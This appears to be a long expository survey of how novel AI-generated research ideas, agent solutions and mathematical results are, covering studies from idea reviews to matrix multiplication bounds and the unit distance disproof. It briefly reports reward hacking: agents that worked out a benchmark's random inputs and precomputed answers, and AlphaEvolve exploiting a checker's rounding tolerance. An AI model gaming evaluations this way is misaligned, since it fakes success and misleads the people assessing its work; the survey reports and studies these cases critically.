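The comparison probably favoured the model. Most of the human participants thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The system generated about 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which roughly 200 were distinct, and submitted those it ranked highest. The reviewers also often disagreed. When they were split into two halves, one half's rankings predicted which proposals the other half would place near the top or bottom with only 56 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

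For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned 24 of the model's proposals and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Other researchers reviewed the results blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Because there were only 43 projects, this reversal is less certain than the larger fall in the model's scores.

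Novelty scores also fell, although the ideas were the same. A vague or impractical plan may look original until someone has to turn it into an experiment.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise an old idea. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for the source of each idea instead of rating its novelty. The experts found that 24 per cent of the documents either followed an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work. The documents did not cite those sources, and the source papers' authors confirmed the matches. Automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching these cases because the wording was new.

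Ordinary blind review probably overstates novelty. A reviewer with a dozen proposals to score has little reason to spend an afternoon searching for an earlier paper that resembles one of them, and missing such a paper can only make the idea look newer than it is. Review may overstate the novelty of human proposals too.

### What 252 engineering solutions consisted of

When the task is to improve a program, a computer can measure whether a solution works, so graders need to judge only its novelty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave 36 such tasks to agents based on seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each task came with a correct but deliberately poor program, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and an automatic score. Every model tried every task three times, and the researchers kept its best attempt at each, which left 252 solutions.

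Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these solutions into eight categories. For each one, it received the task, its standard technique, and the agent's changes and notes, but not the expert's reference solution. It was instructed to judge whether a competent practitioner would recognise the core idea as a known technique, and to assume so when in doubt.

| Category | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking known techniques | A standard index for searching documents, plus about a dozen known ways to speed it up | 111 (44.0%) |
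| Exploiting the evaluation | Working out how the test generates its random inputs, then computing every answer before the timer starts | 16 (6.3%) |
| Novel approach | Described below | 3 (1.2%) |
| The other five categories together | Tuning settings, or replacing a slow method with one from a textbook | 122 (48.4%) |

The three novel solutions came from models in different parts of the ranking, but none came from the two highest-scoring models. GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares numbers without spare working bits. Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving and then correcting the result. LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits of its weights as possible, and found that the whole network depended on a handful of bits in one type of layer. Li and colleagues say that none of the three introduced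 a new basic technique. Each recombined familiar components in a way that the standard approach would not suggest.

The 1.2 per cent figure is probably too low an estimate of how often the agents tried something new. People reviewed only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled novel, so they could remove that label but not add it to others. Keeping the best of three attempts also discards any new approach that scored worse than a conventional one.

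One of the three labels is open to doubt for a different reason. The instructions to Opus 4.8, the judge, included examples of what should count as novel. One example turned a bit-flipping task into an analysis of which weight makes the network collapse when set to zero. LongCat-2.0 did something close to this, so the instructions had practically given the judge that label in advance.

Li and colleagues also point out that agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit the evaluation than to produce something novel. Their counts show this, but partly because they told the judge never to call an exploit novel, "no matter how clever". The earlier cases of specification gaming suggest that most of the 16 exploits would not have been judged novel even without that instruction, though a few might have.

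### Further from human solutions, but seldom better

Many users of Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, publish their code in documents called notebooks. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) used these notebooks as a record of what people had tried. They chose ten past competitions, each with between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks, and ran agents based on GPT-5 and on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. An agent had eight hours and up to ten complete attempts per run, and there were eight runs per competition.

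They call their novelty score H-creativity, after Boden, but it measures something narrower than her term. A solution is new if it differs from what people published for that particular competition. The score takes three steps:

1. A language model summarises the agent's solution and all the notebooks in the same format. A program uses embeddings of the summaries to find the notebooks most similar to the solution.
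2. GPT-5 compares the solution with these notebooks on six points: how it divides up the problem, its main algorithm, how it represents the data, how it learns, how the program is organised, and what it uses of the subject itself. A point counts as different only if the solution differs from every one of the notebooks.
3. GPT-5 gives a score from 0 to 4. A solution with no differences gets 0, one minor difference earns 1, one major difference 2, and two or three major differences 3. A score of 4 requires at least four differences, including the division of the problem and the algorithm.

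Suppose the task is to recognise diseased leaves in photographs, and all the retrieved notebooks use neural networks that learn directly from the pixels. An agent instead measures colours and textures with hand-written formulas and passes the results to a set of decision trees. Its solution differs in both algorithm and data representation, so it scores 3, or "largely novel", even though this was a common way to classify images before neural networks became standard. If a single retrieved notebook had used the same method, the score would be 0.

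| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Bronze-medal notebooks | 0.29 |
| Silver-medal notebooks | 0.52 |
| Gold-medal notebooks | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two agent designs | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Solutions written for the wrong competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were more novel than the gold medallists' in nine of the ten competitions. However, only 21 per cent of its runs performed well enough for a medal of any colour. Qwen3-32B, in the same agent design, reached that level in 11 per cent of its runs.

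The last row of the table is a control. Bhushan and colleagues worried that an agent might score highly just by being different, so they took solutions agents had written for one competition and scored them against the notebooks of another with a different type of data. For example, a program for sorting photographs might be graded as an answer to a question about text. These solutions averaged 2.39, well above GPT-5's 1.42, and they conclude that GPT-5's novelty reflects real exploration of the task.

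GPT-5's solutions were closer to the human ones than the irrelevant programs in the control were. But those programs had the highest average score even though they could not have solved the problem, so a program can score high by being irrelevant. GPT-5 scored between the medallists and the control, which could mean that it found good approaches people had overlooked, or that it often chose approaches ill suited to the task. Its results suggest that the second happened a good deal.

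In one run on leaf disease, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty score on its fourth attempt, kept refining that approach, and then got the same accuracy six times in a row. This was typical. Among 92 attempts in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for performance, the agent went on refining the same approach in 87 per cent of cases, and the median improvement on the next attempt was zero.

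The comparison with medallists may also overstate how novel the agents' solutions are. The medal-winning notebooks date from after each competition ended, when anyone could read about the winning approaches. A person who copied one of those approaches could earn a medal-level score with a novelty of 0. In two of the competitions, the gold-medal notebooks had an average novelty of exactly 0.

### Whether a model is a fair judge

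Bhushan and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5, more thoroughly than most. Three trained annotators scored 300 attempts by hand, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.73. Scores from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, correlated at only 0.54. The length of a program or plan did not bias its score.

They also tested whether GPT-5 favoured its own work by having DeepSeek V3.2 score the same attempts. GPT-5 gave higher scores than DeepSeek overall, but the gap was 0.30 on Qwen's solutions and only 0.13 on GPT-5's own.

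All these checks concern a different score, which measures how much an attempt differs from the same agent's earlier attempts. That judgment is easier because the judge can read everything it needs to compare. The researchers did not repeat the checks for the comparison with human notebooks, which the main result depends on. That comparison also depends on the program that retrieves similar notebooks. If the program misses the one notebook that used the same idea, the solution looks new.

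### Less novel ideas that worked better

In a study of automated research on AI safety, human researchers' ideas were more novel, but AI agents' ideas performed better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to correct specific faults in small language models, such as giving in to a user's false belief. The agents worked in teams of five, tested each method they proposed and could read one another's results. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours for each proposal and could not test their ideas.

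Three Claude models each graded the ideas twice. They could search the web and were instructed to look for earlier work before giving a high score, which addresses the weakness Gupta and Pruthi had found in ordinary review. They scored each idea from 1 to 100 on dissimilarity, or how different it was from published methods, and on surprise, or how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would have been to think of it. The surprise score is close to patent law's test of obviousness.

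| Ideas | Number graded | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proposals | 30 | 45 | 42 |
| Agents' typical ideas | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Agents' winning ideas | 7 | 42 | 36 |

On the surprise scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a less obvious adaptation built from known parts. The average human proposal barely reached the higher band. No group came near 81, the lowest score that indicates a new mechanism. The winning ideas scored a little higher than typical ones, but there were only seven of them, so the difference may be due to chance.

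The agents' best method outperformed the best human proposal for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the agents' result was the best of about 150 tested methods, while the people had to submit their ideas untested. Still, the result shows that a fairly predictable idea can be the most useful one available.

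Human and automated ideas could be similar. For example, the two best methods against lying, one human and one automated, both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally. The human method focused the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the question was true, so the model could not succeed just by contradicting whatever it was told.

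No person graded these ideas for novelty. The judges and the agents were all Claude models, which could distort the scores in either direction. A Claude judge might give higher scores to ideas like its own, in which case the human lead is larger than it appears. It might also rate an idea as predictable because it would have generated the same one, even if most researchers would not have, and that would exaggerate the lead.

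The agents tended to settle on one approach. When the fault was giving in to users, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own firmer answers, as the published literature recommends. Chen and colleagues therefore reran the search for two of the faults and let agents test a method only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated it above 60 for surprise.

| Fault | Best human idea | Agents' winner without the filter | Agents' winner with the filter |
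|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to users | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Seeking power | 41 | 42 | 66 |

Part of this rise was guaranteed, because the agents could keep resubmitting until Sonnet 5 accepted something, and Sonnet 5 was also one of the three models that graded novelty. But the filtered methods still did at least as well as the others on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate audit, another model held conversations designed to provoke the fault. The more novel method was much better at preventing power-seeking, but it was worse than the ordinary winner at stopping models from giving in to users, and barely better than no training.

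### Multiplying quality by novelty

These studies report novelty and performance separately. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, combine them into a single score for computer programs:

creativity = the average of (quality × novelty).

Quality is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Novelty is the program's distance from a reference program,

novelty = (1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*/*t*).

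Here *s* is the similarity of the two programs' embeddings. The other part breaks both programs into overlapping sequences of four characters. *t* is the number of different sequences found in either program, and *m* is the number found in both.

Suppose a model writes four programs:

| Program | Passes its tests | Novelty | Quality × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
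| C | no | 1.6 | 0 |
| D | no | 0.4 | 0 |

The model's creativity score is 1.2/4 = 0.3. Multiplying quality by novelty, like taking the harmonic mean used for poems and stories, gives a low score to output that is only good or only new. Quality here is either pass or fail, so program C, which fails, scores zero even though it is the most unusual.

The distance can overstate how different two pieces of code are. The lines "total=a+b" and "total=b+a" do the same thing. Each contains six sequences of four characters, and three of the nine distinct sequences appear in both lines, so the second part of the formula gives 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. A single swap like this would hardly matter in a program of normal length, and the embeddings should reflect that the lines are equivalent. Still, a model could raise its score somewhat by writing familiar methods in an unfamiliar way.

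The choice of reference program matters more. In 551 of the problems, the model must solve a task without a technique, such as a particular operator, that an ordinary solution uses, and novelty is the distance from that ordinary solution. The other 1,308 problems require the model to combine the functions of existing programs, and novelty is the average distance from those programs. A program that merges two others is bound to differ from each of them. Neither comparison shows whether anyone has written such a program before.

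As with the harmonic mean, better quality alone can raise the score. On the merging problems, Qwen2.5-7B passed 9.2 per cent of the time with an average novelty of 1.56, for a creativity score of 0.168. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, passed 36.4 per cent of the time with a novelty of 1.64, for a creativity score of 0.509. Creativity tripled although novelty barely rose. Across the sizes of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger models scored higher on creativity because they passed more often, even though their novelty levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues call this shift towards correct but more conventional programs "convergence-by-scaling".

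### Why the results conflict

Li and colleagues found almost nothing novel in the work of seven strong models, while Bhushan and colleagues found an older model's work more novel than that of gold medallists. Most of this difference comes from how they measured novelty. The decision trees in the leaf example would score 3 out of 4 against the Kaggle notebooks, but Opus 4.8 would have classified them as known techniques, because any practitioner would recognise them. Both results can be right if agents often use well-known methods that nobody in a particular competition used.

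Graders also started from different assumptions. Si's reviewers rated each proposal at face value, Gupta and Pruthi's experts searched for a source, and Opus 4.8 was instructed to treat doubtful cases as known. Graders who demand stronger evidence of novelty will find less novelty in the same work, so a rate of novel solutions means little without the grading rule.

Si's first study and the one by Chen and colleagues are harder to reconcile. In 2024, human reviewers found the model's ideas more novel than the human ones, but in 2026 Claude models acting as judges found the reverse. The tasks also differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet only had to propose ideas, whereas the later agents were competing for a high score and could see which published methods already worked. The task probably accounts for part of the difference in results, because the later agents produced far less predictable ideas once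 the filter required them to.

The studies also differ on whether novelty helps. Among the Kaggle medallists, gold-medal notebooks were more novel than silver ones, and silver more than bronze. Within GPT-5's runs, changes in how far an attempt departed from earlier ones had practically no correlation with changes in performance (−0.02). The medallists' averages leave out people who tried something strange and failed, because they did not win medals, whereas the agents' failures were all counted as long as the program ran. A fair comparison would need the failed experiments of people who went on to win gold, which few competitors publish.

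## Algorithms and constructions found by guided search

When a program can measure a result exactly, nobody needs to judge whether the result is new. If every known method for a calculation needs at least 49 multiplications, and a system finds a correct one that needs 48, it cannot have copied the method from its training data unless someone had already published it and the record-keepers missed it.

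Systems that set such records usually combine a trained network with a search. People write a program that rejects incorrect candidates and gives the rest an exact score, such as the number of multiplications an algorithm needs. The network proposes candidates, the program scores them, and the system keeps and varies the best ones. The search can succeed even when most proposals are worthless, because a bad one wastes only the time spent generating and scoring it.

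### Strassen's seven multiplications

Matrix multiplication has the longest history of such records. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) by one with rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*) gives a matrix with rows

(*ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*) and (*ce* + *dg*, *cf* + *dh*).

This takes eight multiplications if one works it out directly. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

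*m*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*), *m*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*, *m*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*), *m*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*),

*m*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*, *m*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*), *m*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*).

The rows of the answer are then

(*m*₁ + *m*₄ − *m*₅ + *m*₇, *m*₃ + *m*₅) and (*m*₂ + *m*₄, *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₆).

This is inefficient for single numbers, because it takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four additions. But the letters can also stand for matrices, and adding matrices takes much less computation than multiplying them. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns splits into four blocks of 512, each of those into four blocks of 256, and so on through ten levels. Using seven products at each level instead of eight reduces the total from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion multiplications, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million.

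For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the work grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) gives this exponent as just under 2.808. The direct method has an exponent of 3. Researchers write *ω* for the lowest exponent that any method can approach, which cannot be below 2 because the answer has *n*² entries.

### Fewer multiplications for small matrices

AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2022, used AlphaZero's methods to search for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. It treated the search as a game that starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers recording which products belong in which entry of the answer. Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the array. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct algorithm, and fewer moves earn a better score. AlphaTensor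 learned from its own games and from artificial puzzles with known solutions, not from algorithms people had designed.

Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49 multiplications to multiply two four-by-four matrices. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, it reduced the number for five-by-five matrices from 98 to 96. For ordinary numbers, it found a way to multiply a four-by-five matrix by a five-by-five one with 76 multiplications instead of 80.

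The record of 96 lasted less than a week. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer transformed AlphaTensor's scheme until one multiplication became unnecessary, which left 95. They soon published a general method that uses no neural network. It takes a random walk through correct schemes, repeatedly choosing two multiplications with a common factor and rewriting them by the identity

*a* · *b* · *c* + *a* · *b*′ · *c*′ = *a* · (*b* + *b*′) · *c* + *a* · *b*′ · (*c*′ − *c*).

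Here *a* is a combination of entries from one matrix, *b* and *b*′ are combinations from the other, and *c* and *c*′ specify where the products go in the answer. Each step leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but after many steps two of the multiplications may merge into one.

In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which the language model Gemini writes and revises computer programs. For matrix multiplication, these programs search numerically for good schemes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Its most widely known scheme multiplies four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

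People had multiplied four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications before. Shmuel Winograd's method of 1968 relies on the identity

(*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) = *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *y*₁*y*₂.

One multiplication gives two of the products needed for an entry, plus two unwanted ones. The unwanted *x*₁*x*₂ is the same for a whole row of the answer and *y*₁*y*₂ for a whole column, so each needs calculating only once per row or column. That makes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970. But the identity assumes that *y*₂*x*₂ equals *x*₂*y*₂, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices, so these methods cannot be applied to blocks and do not lower the exponent. AlphaEvolve's scheme can be applied to blocks. A few weeks after its announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into one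 that needs no complex numbers.

| Method for four-by-four matrices | Multiplications | Where it works | Usable on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 64 | everywhere | yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | where order does not matter | no |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | everywhere | yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | where order does not matter and one can halve | no |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | modulo 2 | yes |
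| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025 | 48 | wherever one can halve | yes |

AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications give an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reports that people had already reached 2.78 in 1979, by methods that save time only for enormous matrices.

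### The exponent falls to 9/4

The lowest exponents came from a technique called the laser method, which had brought the bound on *ω* down to 2.375477 by 1990. Progress then slowed, and each later improvement required solving a larger numerical optimisation problem. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They thought further work of this kind might bring modest gains, but larger ones would probably need new mathematical ideas.

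On 6 October, Zadeh published an upper bound on *ω* of 2.37115924, and OpenAI released a proof by its models that *ω* is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The second improvement is about 28 times as large as all the earlier progress since 1990. It came from a language model writing a proof, not from a network and a scoring program improving candidates. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says the proof used "a completely different approach".

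The proof starts from polynomials, which can be multiplied using few multiplications of their coefficients. To multiply *p* + *qx* by *r* + *sx*, we need only calculate *pr*, *qs* and (*p* + *q*)(*r* + *s*), because subtracting *pr* and *qs* from the last product leaves the middle coefficient, *ps* + *qr*. In general, multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients takes only about *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications instead of *ab*.

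Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a simplified version of the argument. They define a number *P*(*a*, *b*) that measures how much matrix multiplication one such polynomial product can be made to do. A product with lengths *a* and 4*a* − 1 can do the work of three products with lengths *a* and *a*. As Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain, the lowest coefficients of the longer polynomial handle one of the three and the highest handle another, and the proof squeezes in the third in a rearranged form. Together with a few other properties of *P*, this implies that *P*(*a*, *a*) is at least *a*^(4/3). The low cost of polynomial multiplication limits it from above, so

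*a*^(4/3) ≤ *P*(*a*, *a*) ≤ (2*a* − 1)^(3/*ω*).

This can hold for arbitrarily large *a* only if 4/3 ≤ 3/*ω*, which means that *ω* ≤ 9/4.

Lean has checked the bound. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists OpenAI's proof for complex numbers as formalised. Doğan and colleagues provide a separate Lean proof of their own version, which covers every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

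Xie used AI systems to compare the proof with earlier work and found that its ingredients were established, but found no earlier work that combined them in a similar way. Those ingredients had long been sufficient to obtain a better bound than any from the laser method. Doğan and colleagues obtained such a bound, 2.3212, in a few lines by applying the proof's central inequality to an object that Strassen had studied in the 1980s.

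OpenAI's proof did not supply an algorithm. At the end of October, Pass (2026) constructed one explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but it would be faster only for matrices far too large to exist. Amanov and colleagues showed that no further combination of the proof's ingredients could lower the bound. On 24 November OpenAI posted a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. It refutes the long-standing conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Maier calls the accompanying machine-checked proof partial. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the Lean files passed two separate checkers.

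OpenAI published that proof without noticing another result in it, which the developers clearly had not anticipated. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, two outside mathematicians saw that one step established a new lower limit on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier limits for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the list, and this one grows faster.

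### Cap sets and 67 other problems

FunSearch, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, also had a language model write programs that construct mathematical objects. Its best-known result, published in 2023, is about cap sets, which can be illustrated with the card game Set. The game has 81 cards, each with four features that come in three versions. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such trio, and the largest has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and FunSearch's program constructed a cap set of 512, beating the previous record of 496.

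Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tested AlphaEvolve much more broadly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, they had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. The 23 improvements are stronger evidence of new solutions than the 36 ties, since a solution that equals the best known one might have come from the training data. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant field might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two for each, often without being experts.

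AlphaEvolve was also good at exploiting flaws in the scoring programs. In one case Tao described on his blog, the task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot. If a checker ignores differences below a billionth, for instance, then four points within a ten-billionth of one another count as equally far from any other corner. A verified record is therefore convincing only if the checker is sound. Dupont and colleagues guarded against such errors by converting their solution to exact fractions and recalculating the bound with rigorous limits on every rounding error.

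A later experiment with AlphaEvolve produced something its users had not been looking for. Mathematicians link the possible orders of a deck of cards into a network by swapping pairs of cards, and they study "intervals", which contain all the orders lying between two given ones. In October 2025, a group that included Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson had AlphaEvolve look for intervals that score highly on a particular measure of complexity. It wrote a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two, and the group then worked out that the intervals it produced were hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube.

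"We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine. This is good evidence that nobody expected the result, because the group's request records what they were looking for. Williamson said the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years. But AlphaEvolve only produced the program, and people had to recognise the hypercubes in it.

### Elliptic curves with many solutions

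An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Some solutions are whole numbers or fractions, such as *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, which is another solution of this kind. Repeating similar steps gives infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions of this kind needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve has rank 1.

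*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. Anyone can check such a record, because the independent solutions can be listed and tested. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. The curves are new, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, when he searched families whose members all have many independent solutions instead of testing curves at random.

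### How much the network contributes

A record-setting result does not show how much the network contributed, because a search that tests millions of candidates might have succeeded with a much cruder source of proposals. Researchers can investigate this by removing the network, replacing it with something simpler, or measuring the result before the network is used.

Dupont and colleagues provide the clearest measurement for matrix multiplication. Earlier researchers had solved a version of the optimisation problem with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. Dupont's group rewrote the problem to run on graphics processors, which let them handle nearly seven million, and designed a gradient-based optimiser. They then had AlphaEvolve modify the optimiser's code.

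| Stage | Total reduction in the bound |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own optimiser | about 0.000097 |
| After AlphaEvolve modified it | about 0.000162 |

AlphaEvolve therefore accounted for about 40 per cent of the gain. The language model's own share may be smaller, because each new version of the program could start from the best solution its parent had found, so later versions benefited from earlier computing time as well as from better code. The researchers do not report how far their own optimiser would have got with the same extra time. Zadeh then used mostly standard numerical methods to improve on their result, rescaling and balancing a smaller version of the problem with 212,820 adjustable numbers.

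Similar caution applies to AlphaTensor, because Kauers and Moosbauer soon beat one of its records with a random walk that used no neural network. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaTensor, because their first improvement started from its scheme. The random walk also relies on an identity that people chose because they understood the problem, whereas AlphaTensor had to learn which moves were promising.

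When DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, it published tests that removed one component of the system at a time. Results on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem got worse when the system always modified the same initial program instead of building on its best ones, and when it used only a small language model. Both the search and the quality of the language model therefore mattered, at least on these problems.

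In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal found that much simpler ways of sampling programs from a language model did as well as elaborate systems of this type, or better. On mathematical problems, performance depended mainly on how people had set up the space of possible solutions and on the subject knowledge in the prompt. The simple methods still relied on a language model, so the result casts doubt on the value of the evolutionary search, not of the model. But it also means that more of the credit belongs to the people who decided what the system should search.

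## Proofs of open problems, examined by specialists

A program can score a method that uses 48 multiplications above one that uses 49, but most open problems have no such score that a search could improve step by step. Even so, since May 2026 language models have found complete proofs for problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Some of those specialists have studied the proofs and recorded which steps they recognised and which they did not.

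Specialists have most closely examined the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026. Lijie Chen had given the problem to an internal OpenAI model, which produced the argument in one attempt, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it. Nine outside mathematicians then published a simpler version of the argument, with individual comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

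### Unit distances in a grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and moving them to form a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. For large *n*, Erdős looked for a distance that occurs very often in a square grid.

The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, such as 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Some numbers are sums of two squares in many ways:

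| Squared distance | Prime factors | Grid points at that distance from a given point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, every point at least 179 steps from the edge has 64 others at a distance of √32,045. Shrinking the grid until √32,045 becomes 1 turns all of these into unit distances. But each doubling in the last column requires another prime, and the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow faster and faster. The number of unit distances is at least

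*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

for some constant *c*. The extra *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, so the exponent must always approach 1. He eventually offered 500 dollars for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper limit on the number of pairs, from 1984, is a constant times *n*^(4/3). Noga Alon writes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had put it on a list of the ten best on 16 April 2026, partly to answer people who thought AI had been solving Erdős's problems only because they were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

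### Fixed primes in growing number fields

Complex numbers make it easier to see why the last column doubles. The grid point (4, 7) becomes 4 + 7*i*, where *i*² = −1, and the primes 5 and 13 each break into a pair of mirror-image factors:

5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*).

Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a point at squared distance 65 from the centre. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*. Each additional prime that factors in this way doubles the number of choices.

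Erdős stayed in this one number system and used more and more primes, whereas OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field is the collection of numbers that can be made from the ordinary fractions and a root of some polynomial by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its members. A number like *a* + *bi* takes two, so Erdős's field has degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, the prime 101 splits into *f* mirror-image pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2ᶠ possibilities from a single prime.

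Every member of such a field has *f* different positions in the plane, because there are *f* essentially different ways to read the field's members as complex numbers. The construction takes all members with a fixed denominator whose *f* positions all lie within a distance *R* of a chosen centre, and plots only one position for each. The model used fields in which a number at distance 1 from zero in one position is at distance 1 from zero in all of them. Adding such a number to a member moves each of its positions by exactly 1. This gives another point exactly 1 away from the plotted one, and positions well inside the boundary stay inside it.

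Alon and colleagues prove that

number of points ≤ (9*R*²/*δ*²)ᶠ and 2 × number of unit distances ≥ (π*uR*²/4*vδ*²)ᶠ.

Here *uᶠ* is a lower bound on how many members lie at distance 1 from zero, *δ* is a minimum spacing, and *v* measures how thinly the members are spread. Dividing one quantity by the other cancels *R* and *δ*, so the number of unit distances grows faster than the number of points if *u* is more than 36*v*/π.

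Suppose there are 100ᶠ points and 110ᶠ unit distances. Since log 110/log 100 is about 1.02, the number of unit distances is the number of points to the power 1.02, whatever *f* is. In the grid, the exponent approaches 1 as the number of points grows, but here it stays the same, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

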